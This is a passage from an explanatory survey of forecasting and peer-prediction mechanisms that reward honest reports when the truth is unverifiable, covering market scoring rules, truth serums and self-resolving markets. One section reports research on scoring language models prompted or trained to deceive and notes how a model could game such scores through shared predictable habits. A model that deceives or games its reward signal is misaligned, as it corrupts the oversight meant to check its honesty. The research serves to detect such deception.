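- If they are strong complements, traders delay. Rank them by the date of their last chance to trade. Nobody reveals anything until everyone ranked earlier has finished.

Conversely, if the signals aren't strong substitutes, there is some order of trading for which rushing is not an equilibrium, and if they aren't strong complements, there is some order for which delaying is not an equilibrium.

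Gao and colleagues had already found the delaying pattern for independent signals under the logarithmic rule. They think something similar would happen if traders chose when to trade. With three traders and 100 possible trading times, their results suggest that the forecast would contain no private information for the first 97. A sponsor who needs the forecast halfway through would get none of that information, even though the final forecast might be perfect.

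A laboratory experiment by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami, as Gao and colleagues recount it, gives the theory some support. Participants traded under market scoring rules, some with signals that were independent given the outcome and others with signals that were independent outright. The experimenters also varied whether trading followed a fixed order that everyone knew. When it did, participants' strategic behaviour agreed with the predictions of Chen and colleagues. The theory describes this setting, but most real markets let people trade whenever they like, so a trader who withholds information can't be sure of trading last.

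### Forecasts that get there eventually

Delay is harder to analyse in a market with no fixed last round, because traders can always trade again. Chen and colleagues prove that with independent signals, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades. If one did, whoever made the second-to-last revealing trade would do better to mislead the last trader and trade again afterwards.

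The forecast can still approach the right answer. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that if a security is *separable* and there are infinitely many trading periods, its price comes to reflect all the traders' information in every equilibrium. A security is not separable if, under some prior, its value is uncertain yet all traders give the same estimate after looking at their private information (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2026, *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*).

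A bet that both firms will bid is separable. If the outcome is uncertain, there is some chance that one trader's firm isn't bidding, and that trader will know the bet is worthless. When both firms are bidding, both traders think the bet is worth something. Their estimates therefore can't be the same in every case, so somebody will eventually have a reason to trade.

A bet that *exactly one* firm will bid is not separable. Suppose each firm has a 50% chance of bidding, instead of 40%. Alice and Bob each forecast 50% whatever their own firm decides, so they agree immediately and never change their minds, although together they know the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck call this *false consensus*, and it happens here without anyone being strategic. The caucus-goer and the political analyst from the Iowa example have the same problem.

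This kind of failure requires an exact balance. At 40%, Alice's honest forecast reveals her firm's decision, and the three-round market ends at the right answer. But Ostrovsky's guarantee requires his condition to hold for every prior, so it doesn't apply to this bet.

Signals that are independent given the outcome can't produce false consensus. Kong and Schoenebeck show that, for such signals, if no trader can expect to earn more than ε bits from their remaining information, the forecast is missing at most ε bits times the number of traders. With ten traders and an ε of 0.01, that is at most 0.1 bits. The bound doesn't hold in the balanced bidding market, where neither trader can expect to earn anything but the forecast is missing a full bit.

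A sponsor usually doesn't know who will trade or what they will know, so separability is hard to check. Galanis and Mikhalishchev show that only two types of security are separable whatever information the traders have. One pays one amount in a single state of the world and a different amount in all the others, like the bet that both firms will bid. The other pays the most in one state, the least in another, and the same middle amount in all the rest.

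### When traders can buy more information

Galanis and Mikhalishchev then let traders buy additional signals before each trade. If the signals are cheap enough, a market in any security that pays a different amount in every state gathers all the information, whoever the traders are. A false consensus breaks down because some trader finds it worthwhile to buy a signal. As the cost of signals falls, the average opinion in a poll gradually becomes more accurate, but a market can keep failing to gather the information until the cost crosses a threshold, after which it succeeds in every equilibrium.

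Even when information is cheap, the forecast of whether exactly one firm will bid can stay wrong. Suppose there is a 99% chance that exactly one firm will bid, with each firm equally likely to be the bidder, and the remaining 1% is split equally between both bidding and neither bidding. Alice and Bob each forecast 99%, whatever their own firms decide. Even a perfect investigation would be worth only 0.08 bits on average, so if it costs more than that, nobody pays for it, and the forecast stays at 99% even when the answer is no. If investigation becomes cheaper, the same problem arises at a more lopsided prior.

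In principle, the sponsor could avoid this by offering a security that pays a slightly different amount for each of the four combinations of decisions. The sponsor would then have to find out afterwards what each firm did, not just whether exactly one of them bid. Like Ostrovsky's theorem, the result only covers where the price ends up after unlimited trading, so the price may not get there before the sponsor has to make a decision.

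### Paying for early honesty

The simplest remedy is to let each person trade once, at a set time. In the bidding market, Alice would report her firm's decision in round one, Bob would complete the answer, and the final forecast would be perfect. But Alice would earn 0.028 bits and Bob 0.971, so she might not bother to get her information if doing so took effort. The sponsor would also have to stop her from opening a second account.

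Another option is to look for a scoring rule that makes the traders' signals substitutes, but Chen and Waggoner show that one doesn't always exist. In the balanced bidding market, for example, one firm's decision doesn't change the forecast, so no scoring rule based on forecasts can reward a trader for revealing only that decision.

Chen and colleagues propose *discounting*, which shrinks both gains and losses on later trades. They prove that with discounting, the forecast in a two-trader market with independent signals approaches the fully informed forecast exponentially fast in every equilibrium. They also cite an experiment by Axelrod and colleagues in which a form of discounting led people to trade earlier in a pool-betting market.

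When signals are strong complements, though, a modest discount does little to make Alice speak first. In the bidding market, she prefers silence to honesty unless the sponsor cuts round-three payments by about 97%. The guaranteed rate of convergence can also be very slow. It depends on the sum of what each trader would earn by trading first, divided by what their information is worth jointly. This ratio is 1.21 for the engineers and 0.056 for the bidders. If payments halve after each of Bob's trades, the basic step in Chen and colleagues' proof allows 97% of the bidders' missing information to remain so after ten trades. The actual equilibrium may do better, but by the ninth trade, someone with important new information would earn only a sixteenth of the normal reward.

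Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, ask for much more: honesty should be each trader's best strategy even if everyone else is manipulating the market. They identify three conditions that an ordinary scoring-rule market needs for traders to be truthful:

- Traders take part in a fixed order.
- Each reports only once and influences others only through that report.
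- Each expects that taking other people's views into account won't reduce their own payment.

Because these conditions rarely hold in practice, Ghoneim and Williamson design markets that don't need them. The sponsor must make additional payments, which raises its maximum possible loss. They prove that no smaller increase would let a sponsor drop the conditions.

The bidding market illustrates why this is expensive. By speaking first, Alice gives up the 0.943 bits she could have gained by waiting. A sponsor who lets her keep the option of waiting has to compensate her for that loss, on top of the 0.999 bits it already expects to pay the two traders. It would pay nearly twice as much for the same final forecast, but would get Alice's information in round one.

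## Reports scored by how well they predict other people's reports

The markets in the last two sections settle when somebody announces the answer. Nobody will ever announce whether a restaurant is good or an essay deserved a B, and only drivers know how many of them text at the wheel. A payer can still compare one person's report with another's. In *peer prediction*, a reporter earns more the better their report predicts that of another person, the *reference agent*, whose report stands in for the truth.

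A simple bonus for agreement doesn't work. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced the method, gives an example with two equally common types of product. Buyers like the better type 85% of the time and the worse type 45% of the time. A buyer who disliked hers suspects that it is the worse type, but she still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it. She is therefore more likely to earn the bonus if she claims that she liked it.

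In Miller and colleagues' method, the payer forecasts what the reference agent will say, starting at a 65% chance of "liked it". The payer updates this forecast with Bayes' rule after the first buyer's report, to 71% after a like or 54% after a dislike, and pays that buyer the updated forecast's score. Subtracting the old forecast's score, as Hanson's rule does, changes the amounts but not the incentives. With that subtraction and the logarithmic rule, the disappointed buyer earns 0.04 bits on average by telling the truth and loses 0.06 by lying.

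### Two reviewers of one appliance

Suppose half of all appliances are good and two reviewers test the same one. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The probability that they agree, because both are right or both are wrong, is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A report of "high" from one reviewer therefore raises the payer's forecast that the other will say "high" from 50% to 68%. The first reviewer earns log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 bits if the other agrees and loses 0.644 bits otherwise.

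If the peer is honest, an honest reviewer earns

0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 = 0.096 bits

on average. A reviewer who tosses a coin agrees with the peer half the time and loses 0.100 bits. One who reports the opposite of what she found loses 0.296. The coin-flipper of the first section collected the full fee from a payer who looked only at the predictor's beliefs. Here an honest peer is enough to make coin-flipping unprofitable, although nobody ever learns whether the appliance was good.

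Honesty is best for the same reason as under any strictly proper scoring rule. The payer turns an honest report into the forecast the reviewer would make herself, and any other report into one she thinks is worse. This holds only if the peer is honest too, so honesty is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone.

The payment is small because the peer makes mistakes too. Each verdict carries 0.278 bits about the appliance but only 0.096 bits about the other verdict. The payer can scale up the payments to cover the cost of testing. If a test costs $5 and reviewers can decline the job, the payer must offer at least $52 per bit. Miller and colleagues suggest the same scaling to outweigh a conflict of interest, such as a reviewer's friendship with the manufacturer.

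### Agreeing without looking

If both reviewers always say "high", they always agree, and each earns 0.444 bits. At $52 per bit, that is about $23 for no work, whereas honest reviewers earn $5 and spend it on testing. This is also an equilibrium, since a reviewer who switches to "low" loses 0.644 bits.

Economists call such an equilibrium *uninformative*, because the reports don't depend on what anybody observed. No peer-prediction method can rule these equilibria out, because if nobody else's report depends on the appliance, testing it can't help a reviewer predict the other reports. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that honesty typically isn't the best-paid equilibrium under the original method.

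Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms*, an explainer for general readers, suggests that one participant with a reputation for scrupulous honesty may be enough to make everyone expect the truth. In the example, suppose a reviewer has found a fault and thinks that her peer is either honest or always says "high". She does better to report the fault only if she thinks the peer is more than 74% likely to be honest. The one honest participant would therefore have to serve as the reference agent about three-quarters of the time.

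Miller and colleagues propose choosing the reference agent at random after the reports are in, which makes collusion harder to arrange. The payer can also charge each reviewer what another reviewer earns, so that the payments always add up to zero and the group can't profit. But then reviewers who all say "high" break even, while honest reviewers break even on average before paying for their tests.

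### Asking for a prediction as well

Miller's method also requires the payer to know how common good appliances are and how reliable the reviewers are. Suppose a famous brand makes good appliances 90% of the time, but the payer assumes 50%. A reviewer who finds a fault thinks her peer has a 62% chance of saying "high". Reporting the fault now loses her 0.23 bits on average, and hiding it earns her 0.03. Miller and colleagues would let her state her beliefs about the brand before she sees the appliance.

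Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks every respondent for two things: their own answer and a prediction of how everybody else will answer. The method rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be *more common than people predicted*. The score for an answer is

log₂(share who gave it / share that people predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average. If 30% of drivers admit to texting at the wheel and the typical prediction was 20%, a yes earns 0.585 bits and a no loses 0.193.

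A driver who texts treats her own habit as evidence that the habit is common. She therefore expects the true share to be higher than other people's average prediction, so yes is her best answer even if she is sure that most people will say no. If everyone says yes and predicts that everyone will, the score is log₂(1/1), which is zero, so this kind of collusion earns nothing.

The guarantee assumes an infinite number of respondents. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes devised a version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three. It takes one person's prediction, moves it up or down according to a second person's answer, and scores the result against a third person's answer. If the first person predicts 30% yes, a yes from the second moves the forecast to 60% and a no moves it to zero. An honest forecast should shift toward the second person's true answer, so reporting that answer moves the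 forecast in the right direction.

### Comparing answers across many items

Predictions are a nuisance to collect, and in 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh showed how to score reports without them when reviewers judge several similar items. A reviewer earns one point for agreeing with a peer about the same item. The payer then subtracts the rate at which her answers match the peer's answers about different items, which is the agreement their habits alone would produce.

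Two honest reviewers agree about the same appliance 68% of the time and about different appliances 50% of the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18 points. If they always say "high", both rates are 100% and they earn zero. A reviewer who tosses a coin to choose each report also earns zero on average.

This method works only for questions with two possible answers, and it assumes that each reviewer is right at least half the time. Honesty is still a best reply to an honest peer, but not to every strategy a peer might use. For example, an honest reviewer loses 0.18 points against a peer who reverses every verdict.

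In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to longer rating scales with a method called *Correlated Agreement*. It treats two ratings as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Four stars from one reviewer might count as agreeing with five from another. The payer has to know which pairs of ratings go together, or ask enough questions to find out.

### Why noise can't raise the payment

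*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives these methods a common explanation. It proposes paying each reporter the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Honest reporting is then the best strategy because of the *data-processing inequality*: nothing a person does to their own data can increase the information it carries about something else.

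Let X be what a reviewer found, M what she reports and Y what her peer reports. She may lie, leave things out or add noise, but she can only work from X. The information that X and M together carry about Y can be added up in either order:

I(X; Y) + I(M; Y | X) = I(M; Y) + I(X; Y | M).

The second term on the left is zero, because her report adds no information about the peer once we know what she found. The second term on the right can't be negative. So I(M; Y) is at most I(X; Y), which is what she earns by reporting exactly what she found.

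In the appliance example, an honest reviewer earns 0.096 bits. One who reverses a random tenth of her verdicts earns 0.061, and one who tosses a coin earns nothing. The argument holds however the peer behaves, so honesty is a *dominant* strategy, one that always does at least as well as any other. But if the peer ignores the appliances, every strategy earns zero, and nobody has a reason to pay for a test.

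A reviewer who reverses every verdict also loses no pay, because the reversed reports carry the same information as the originals. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that in some settings no payment method can reward honesty more than this relabelling unless the payer knows something about the signals in advance.

Mutual information is defined on probabilities, but the payer sees only a finite list of answers. Kong and Schoenebeck assume infinitely many questions. With few questions, reviewers can manipulate a payer who treats the observed frequencies as probabilities. Suppose there are two appliances. If each reviewer calls one "high" and the other "low", their answers look perfectly informative, even if they disagree about which is which. On average, two honest reviewers earn 0.28 bits, while a reviewer who calls one "high" and the other "low" without testing them earns 0.5 bits against an honest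 peer.

To keep the guarantee, the payer needs an *unbiased* estimate, one that equals the true quantity on average. No such estimate of ordinary mutual information exists for a finite number of questions. Yuqing Kong therefore replaced it with a measure based on a determinant. Put the probabilities of the four possible pairs of answers in a two-by-two table, multiply the two entries where the reviewers agree, and subtract the product of the two where they disagree. For honest reviewers this gives

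0.34 × 0.34 − 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.09.

If a reviewer distorts her answers, the distortion multiplies this number by a factor between −1 and 1. The factor is 0.8 if she reverses a tenth of her verdicts and zero if she decides every verdict by coin toss.

Four questions, divided into two pairs, are enough to calculate a payment based on this measure. A pair scores 1 if both reviewers call the same item "high" and the other "low", −1 if each calls one "high" and the other "low" but they disagree on which is which, and 0 otherwise. The payment is the product of the two scores, which averages 0.032 for honest reviewers. The untested "one of each" strategy now earns nothing on average, because each pair is as likely to score −1 as 1.

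Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, show that with two possible answers, this is the only measure of its kind that a payer can estimate without bias from four or five questions. No such measure exists with three or fewer questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's method works with three only because they assume that reviewers tend to be right.

But asking four questions makes the payment very erratic. Honest reviewers receive zero 92% of the time, and about 30% of their nonzero payments are negative. Aznag and colleagues derive the estimate with the smallest variance for any fixed number of questions. They also find a different measure, based on Brier's scoring rule, that needs fewer than three questions on average if the number of questions can vary.

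### A cheap signal that everyone can see

All of these guarantees assume that a reviewer observes only one thing about each item. In practice, every student reviewing an essay can also see its length at a glance. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this breaks the guarantees, because the payer can't tell which observation students are reporting.

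Suppose half of all appliances have an odd model number. Both reviewers could say "high" for odd numbers and "low" for even ones without testing anything. Their reports would vary from item to item and match every time, as they would if both reviewers judged quality perfectly.

| What the reviewers do | Miller and colleagues' rule, in bits | Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, in points | Mutual information, in bits |
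|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.096 | 0.18 | 0.096 |
| One reverses a tenth of her verdicts | 0.056 | 0.14 | 0.061 |
| One tosses a coin | −0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say "high" | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| Both report the model number | 0.444 | 0.50 | 1 |

The newer rules remove the reward for always saying "high", but all three pay far more for a report based on the model number than for one based on an honest test. The data-processing inequality still means that a reviewer can't gain by distorting the signal she uses, but it doesn't ensure that she uses the signal the payer cares about.

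Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem affects every method that relies only on people's reports and works without advance knowledge of the signals, including truth serums that ask for predictions. For any such method, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting something irrelevant that is easy to observe.

They recommend spot checks by someone trustworthy, such as a teaching assistant who marks a few of the essays. For the unchecked essays, the payer could use peer prediction or pay a flat amount. The flat payment never needs more spot checks than any of the peer-prediction methods they examine, and it gives a stronger guarantee.

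For example, suppose students judge essays with 80% accuracy, reading an essay carefully takes effort equivalent to one point, and the assistant is always right. On a checked essay, a student earns 20 points for agreeing with the assistant, minus 20 times the rate at which the student's mark on one essay matches the assistant's mark on an unrelated one. An honest student averages 6 points, and one who goes by length averages zero. If unchecked essays earn a flat amount, checking 17% of essays makes careful reading worthwhile whatever the other students do.

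If the payer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the unchecked essays, again multiplied by 20, each of those essays earns a student 3.6 points when all the students are honest and 10 points when they all go by length. The payer has to check about 60% of the essays before honesty pays the students better. Peer prediction makes matters worse here because it rewards students for doing what the others do.

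Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown assume that the payer doesn't mind how many points it hands out, which is reasonable for grades but not for money. They report that a peer-grading system with spot checks and flat credit worked well over three years in a large class.

### Halloween sweets and confessions

The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will choose. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Groups of three or four played children who visit one of two houses on Halloween. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown, who can't check, pays according to how the reports compare.

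Each group played 20 or 30 rounds. The players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of earlier reports. They received $1 for taking part plus their average payment per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50. The researchers tried four payment rules, all of which made honesty an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Each player's pay if all name the same sweet | Average pay if all are honest | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
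|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | $0.91 | 46% on M&M's | 5% |
| 2 | $1.50 for either | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3 | $0.80, and not an equilibrium | $0.90 | under 5% on a three-to-one split | none |
| 4 | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% on M&M's | none |

Under the second rule, players converged on gummy bears because those were slightly more common. Some said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately. The third and fourth rules made collusion difficult or unprofitable, as intended, but they didn't make the players honest. More than half of the players under the third rule reported almost at random.

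A fifth group of players received a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they said. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. The comparison isn't entirely fair to peer prediction, because these players were alone and saw nobody else's reports, while the other groups played repeatedly with the same partners and had an unusually good opportunity to coordinate. Players also only had to look at their sweet to tell the truth. A flat payment might do much worse if they had to read an essay first.

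An anonymous 2012 survey of psychologists, as described by Gao, Mao and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec asked researchers whether they had engaged in questionable research practices, and more admitted to it when Prelec's truth serum determined their reward than in a control group. Nobody could verify the admissions, so this interpretation assumes that few people would falsely confess. The honest answer was embarrassing, so an incentive had more dishonesty to correct than in the Halloween game. Other studies have also found truthful reporting under peer prediction, but the evidence remains limited, partly because many of the methods are hard to explain to participants.

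### Language models that predict one another's answers

A language model can calculate how likely a piece of text is, so a payer can apply peer prediction to essays as well as ratings. In 2024, Lu, Xu and colleagues proposed this in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*. A model estimates the probability of one person's written review, first without and then with another person's review of the same item, and the payer rewards the second person according to how much their review raises that probability. In a test on machine-learning conference reviews, those written by humans scored highest on average, followed by those from GPT-4 and then the weaker GPT-3.5.

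One of their two methods shows the model a synopsis of the paper before it makes either prediction, so a reviewer earns nothing for repeating what anyone could learn from the abstract. This version penalised machine-written reviews more effectively. It also helps with low-effort signals, but only those the payer thought to include in the synopsis.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score the answers of language models in a similar way. Several *participants* answer the same question, and a separate model, the *expert*, predicts their answers. For each pair of participants, one answer is the *source* and the other the *target*. The source earns

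log P(target | source) − log P(target),

where the expert supplies both probabilities. This is the accuracy gain of the first section, with the expert as predictor and another model's answer in place of the outcome. The expert needn't know the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the Llama model. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy without using any correct answers as labels. It also worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when that judge had seven billion parameters.

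A separate test measured how well the scores distinguish honest participants from ones prompted to deceive. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap widened, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Larger models, with up to 405 billion parameters, appear only in a test that found stronger models generally get higher scores.

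Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of a weak expert by comparing the expert to a juror. If the juror can work out the answer alone, honest and deceptive sources earn similar amounts because their testimony isn't needed. But when the juror has to rely on testimony, a misleading source makes the prediction visibly worse.

In most pairs of models, the honest participant outscored the deceptive one on 58% to 81% of questions, but in one pair it did so on only 44%. The scores are a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

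In their theory, honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium if participants and experts share the same prior beliefs and the experts predict accurately. If the participants always gave the same false answer, an accurate expert would predict it from the start, so no source could score anything by improving its prediction. In the experiments, the expert was a fixed model that didn't learn the participants' habits. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was more resistant to deception, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

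The training experiment also gave the model little chance to game the score. Qiu and colleagues collected and ranked the answers before training, and only one of the four participants that wrote them was told to deceive. A model that kept generating new answers and learning from their scores could discover that some shared habit of style or reasoning makes its answers easy to predict, much as the players in the Halloween game discovered gummy bears.

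## Markets that settle on a later forecast instead of the outcome

Peer prediction compares reports that people make separately, so the payer still has to merge them. A prediction market merges reports as they arrive, but it needs an outcome to settle on. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) combine the two in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* by settling the market on its last forecast instead of the outcome.

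Suppose a city lowered its speed limit and wants to know whether this reduced road deaths. Nobody can observe the same year under the old limit. Forecasters take turns, and each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and posts a probability once. After every report, the market stops with a fixed probability α. If the last forecast is r, a forecaster who replaced *old* with *new* receives

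b × [r log₂(new/old) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − new)/(1 − old))].

This is Hanson's logarithmic rule averaged over yes and no, treating r as the true probability of yes. With b at $100, someone who raised the forecast from 50% to 80% earns $47.80 if the market ends at 90%, earns $7.80 if it ends at 70%, and loses $32.20 if it ends at 50%.

The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, whatever they posted. Since the market stops at random, they don't know when they post that they are among the last, so they have the same reason as everyone else to forecast carefully.

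A forecaster's best report is the value they expect r to have on average. If they report honestly and later forecasters believe them, that average equals their own belief, because a Bayesian can't expect further evidence to move a belief in a particular direction. But a forecaster can change r by misreporting.

### Misleading the last forecaster

Dana searches the accident records for a pattern that turns up 36% of the time if lower limits save lives and 4% of the time if they don't. Finding it would raise the forecast from 50% to 90%. She doesn't find it, so she now believes there is a 40% chance that lower limits save lives.

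Posting 40% earns her 0.029 bits on average. She could instead post 90%, as though she had found the pattern. The table shows what this earns her if later forecasters believe her and each has an independent piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time.

| Later pieces of evidence | Average final forecast after the lie | Dana's average payment for lying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 1 | 82% | 0.26 bits |
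| 2 | 71% | −0.07 bits |
| 3 | 64% | −0.30 bits |
| 5 | 54% | −0.61 bits |
| No limit | 40% | −1.05 bits |

With one later piece of evidence, Dana earns nine times as much by lying as by telling the truth. The market pays for a large move that the final forecast confirms, and a final forecaster who knows little will confirm whatever Dana posted. With two pieces of evidence, Dana already earns more by being honest. Srinivasan and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a forecaster who believes the probability is 49% can claim 99% and the next person knows almost nothing.

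### Hedging toward the starting forecast

The payer could hide Dana's report from the reference agent, for example by running two separate markets and settling each on the other's last forecast. Dana then can't mislead anyone, but she has a different reason to misreport.

Suppose both markets start at 50%, and Dana has evidence that points to yes and is right 80% of the time, so she puts the probability of yes at 80%. If the reference agent has one piece of evidence of the same quality, there is a 68% chance that it also points to yes and the forecast is 80%. Otherwise the forecast is 20%. The expected forecast is 61%, so Dana earns the most on average by posting 61%. This moves her report toward the 50% prior, the only information she and the reference agent are sure to share.

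Giving the reference agent more evidence also solves this problem. Dana's best report rises to 74% if the reference agent has five pieces of evidence and to 78% with ten. Srinivasan and colleagues still prefer a single market, because two markets would each collect only half the information.

### How many later forecasters are enough

Their first theorem limits how far Dana's expectation of the final forecast can be from her true belief, whatever she posts. Let η be the smallest probability that any forecaster's signal can have under either answer. Let c measure how similar the signals look under a yes and a no, from 0 if one signal settles the question to 1 if signals are useless. With k later signals, the gap is at most

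¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × cᵏ.

If every signal is right 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and c is 0.8, so 21 later forecasters guarantee a gap of less than one percentage point. If every signal is right only 55% of the time, c is about 0.995 and the same guarantee requires 461 later forecasters. Srinivasan and colleagues find that the required number depends far more on how informative the signals are than on how much gain from lying the payer will tolerate.

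If k is large enough, honesty is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, meaning that at every point in the market, nobody expects to gain by being the only one to lie. The payer can make honesty strictly best if they know how different a forecaster's possible signals are. Otherwise they can only ensure that nobody expects to gain more than a small amount ε by lying, since two possible signals might be nearly identical and a forecaster would lose almost nothing by reporting the wrong one.

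A payer who needs k to be 21 and wants about 100 scored forecasters would set α to 1/121. Each forecaster then has a 16% chance of getting the flat fee. There is also a 16% chance that the market stops within its first 21 reports and pays nobody for accuracy.

### What the proof assumes

The forecasters must share a prior, know that they share it, and care only about their average payment. Their signals must be independent given the true answer, which is also the condition under which traders in an ordinary market report at the first opportunity. Different signals must lead to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw. Informed people must also keep joining, because a long line of forecasters who know almost nothing wouldn't correct Dana's lie.

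*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda for networks of linked prediction markets, calls this design the most promising way to settle questions that have no outside answer, but questions several of these assumptions. Suppose the forecasters belong to two camps with different priors, and the final forecaster ignores everyone in the other camp. The market then scores the ignored camp against a belief its members think is wrong, so they would score better by predicting their opponents' view than by stating their own.

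The forecasters must also have no stake in the answer. A company that sells speed cameras might exaggerate for the same reason as the vaccine manufacturer in the flu market. But this market settles on a later forecast, so the company loses less if its exaggeration influences later forecasters.

Anonymous trading creates a further difficulty because the proof requires reports from k different people with separate information after each scored forecast. If the market can't identify its traders, one person with several accounts could supply many of those reports. Srinivasan and colleagues note that a payer with access to k trusted forecasters could put them at the end.

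### Whether empty agreement still pays

Uninformative equilibria still exist, but if everyone posts the same number, every forecaster after the first earns zero because they don't improve on the previous forecast. In the honest equilibrium, these forecasters would earn a positive amount on average.

The first forecaster, however, earns about $92 if the market opens at 50%, everyone posts 99% and b is $100. Honest forecasters together earn at most $100 on average, and they earn that much only if they remove all doubt. A group that pooled its earnings could therefore take nearly the whole subsidy without knowing anything, and so could one person with enough accounts.

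The payer must also settle everyone's payments on the same final forecast. Suppose the market instead paid people sooner by scoring each forecast against the one posted an even number of turns later. Forecasters could then alternate between 1% and 99%. Each report would reverse the previous forecast and match the one used to score it, so forecasters would earn 6.5 bits per report for as long as the market ran.

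### Trials of simpler designs

Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. The existing evidence comes from simpler markets that settle at their own closing price, without the flat fees or the guarantee of enough later information. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) studied such markets as a way to handle distant or counterfactual events. The hope is that traders will take the question at face value because no other way to coordinate is as obvious to all of them.

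Ahlstrom-Vij's later comparison in *Self-resolving Information Markets* supports this. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, describes the experiment. Online participants used play money to bet on the share of black balls in an urn, and saw their own draws and the market price. Markets that settled at their closing price were as accurate as those that settled on the true share. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have realised their market was unusual.

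*Second-generation prediction markets for information aggregation* (Slamka, Jank and Skiera, 2012) compared an ordinary market with three alternatives. Two settled at the closing price, with one closing at a random time and the other at a fixed time. The third settled at the volume-weighted average price. All three were slightly less accurate than the ordinary market. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the incentives work, because it had 78 participants and the three alternatives did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

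*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a test of *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earned more the closer they came to the median forecast of a more skilled group that couldn't see their reports. They were slightly less accurate than people scored against the outcome, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they spent as much time on the questions. This fits the theory that forecasters have less reason to hedge when the reference agent is better informed. The test doesn't show what experts would do if they had private information that the reference group was unlikely to share.

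### Letting the evidence settle the question

A final forecast also doesn't include the reasons to believe it. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market with a chat for sharing information, in which a lottery weighted by the final price picks the winning side. The paper argues informally that participants would share what they know and trade as though the truth decided the result.

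*Evidence Markets*, by Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, instead pays for evidence directly. Traders can submit evidence, a forecast or both. The market can settle on a later outside answer or on the submitted evidence. In the main example, the market is about which language model is best at a task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer.

When the market has collected a set number of questions, K, it works out the share that each model answers correctly. It then draws the winner by lottery. With two models that score θ_A and θ_B, the chance that A wins is

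1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)/τ)).

The *temperature* τ controls how much the scores affect the lottery. At a low temperature, the model with the higher score almost always wins, and at a high temperature, the choice is close to a coin toss.

Suppose K is 100 and a trader has ten questions, six that only A answers correctly and four that only B answers correctly. Everyone else's questions split evenly between A and B. If the trader submits all ten, A finishes with 51 correct answers and B with 49. If the trader withholds the four that favour B, other people's questions replace them, and A finishes with 53 to B's 47. At a temperature of 0.05, withholding them raises A's chance of winning from 60% to 77%.

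The trader hasn't forged anything, and their forecast of 77% is honest. But withholding evidence has changed the event that they are forecasting.

*Evidence Markets* proves that when a trader withholds evidence, the changes in all the models' chances add up to at most the trader's share of the K pieces of evidence, divided by the temperature τ. At a temperature of 1, a trader with a tenth of the evidence can shift each model's chance by at most five percentage points. In the example, the actual shift is one point. The limit doesn't depend on what other people submit, so the market's operator only needs to estimate how much evidence the largest contributor has.

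### Paying for evidence by lowering b

To reward people for submitting evidence, the market reduces b as good evidence accumulates. A trader receives

b_new log₂(new) − b_old log₂(old),

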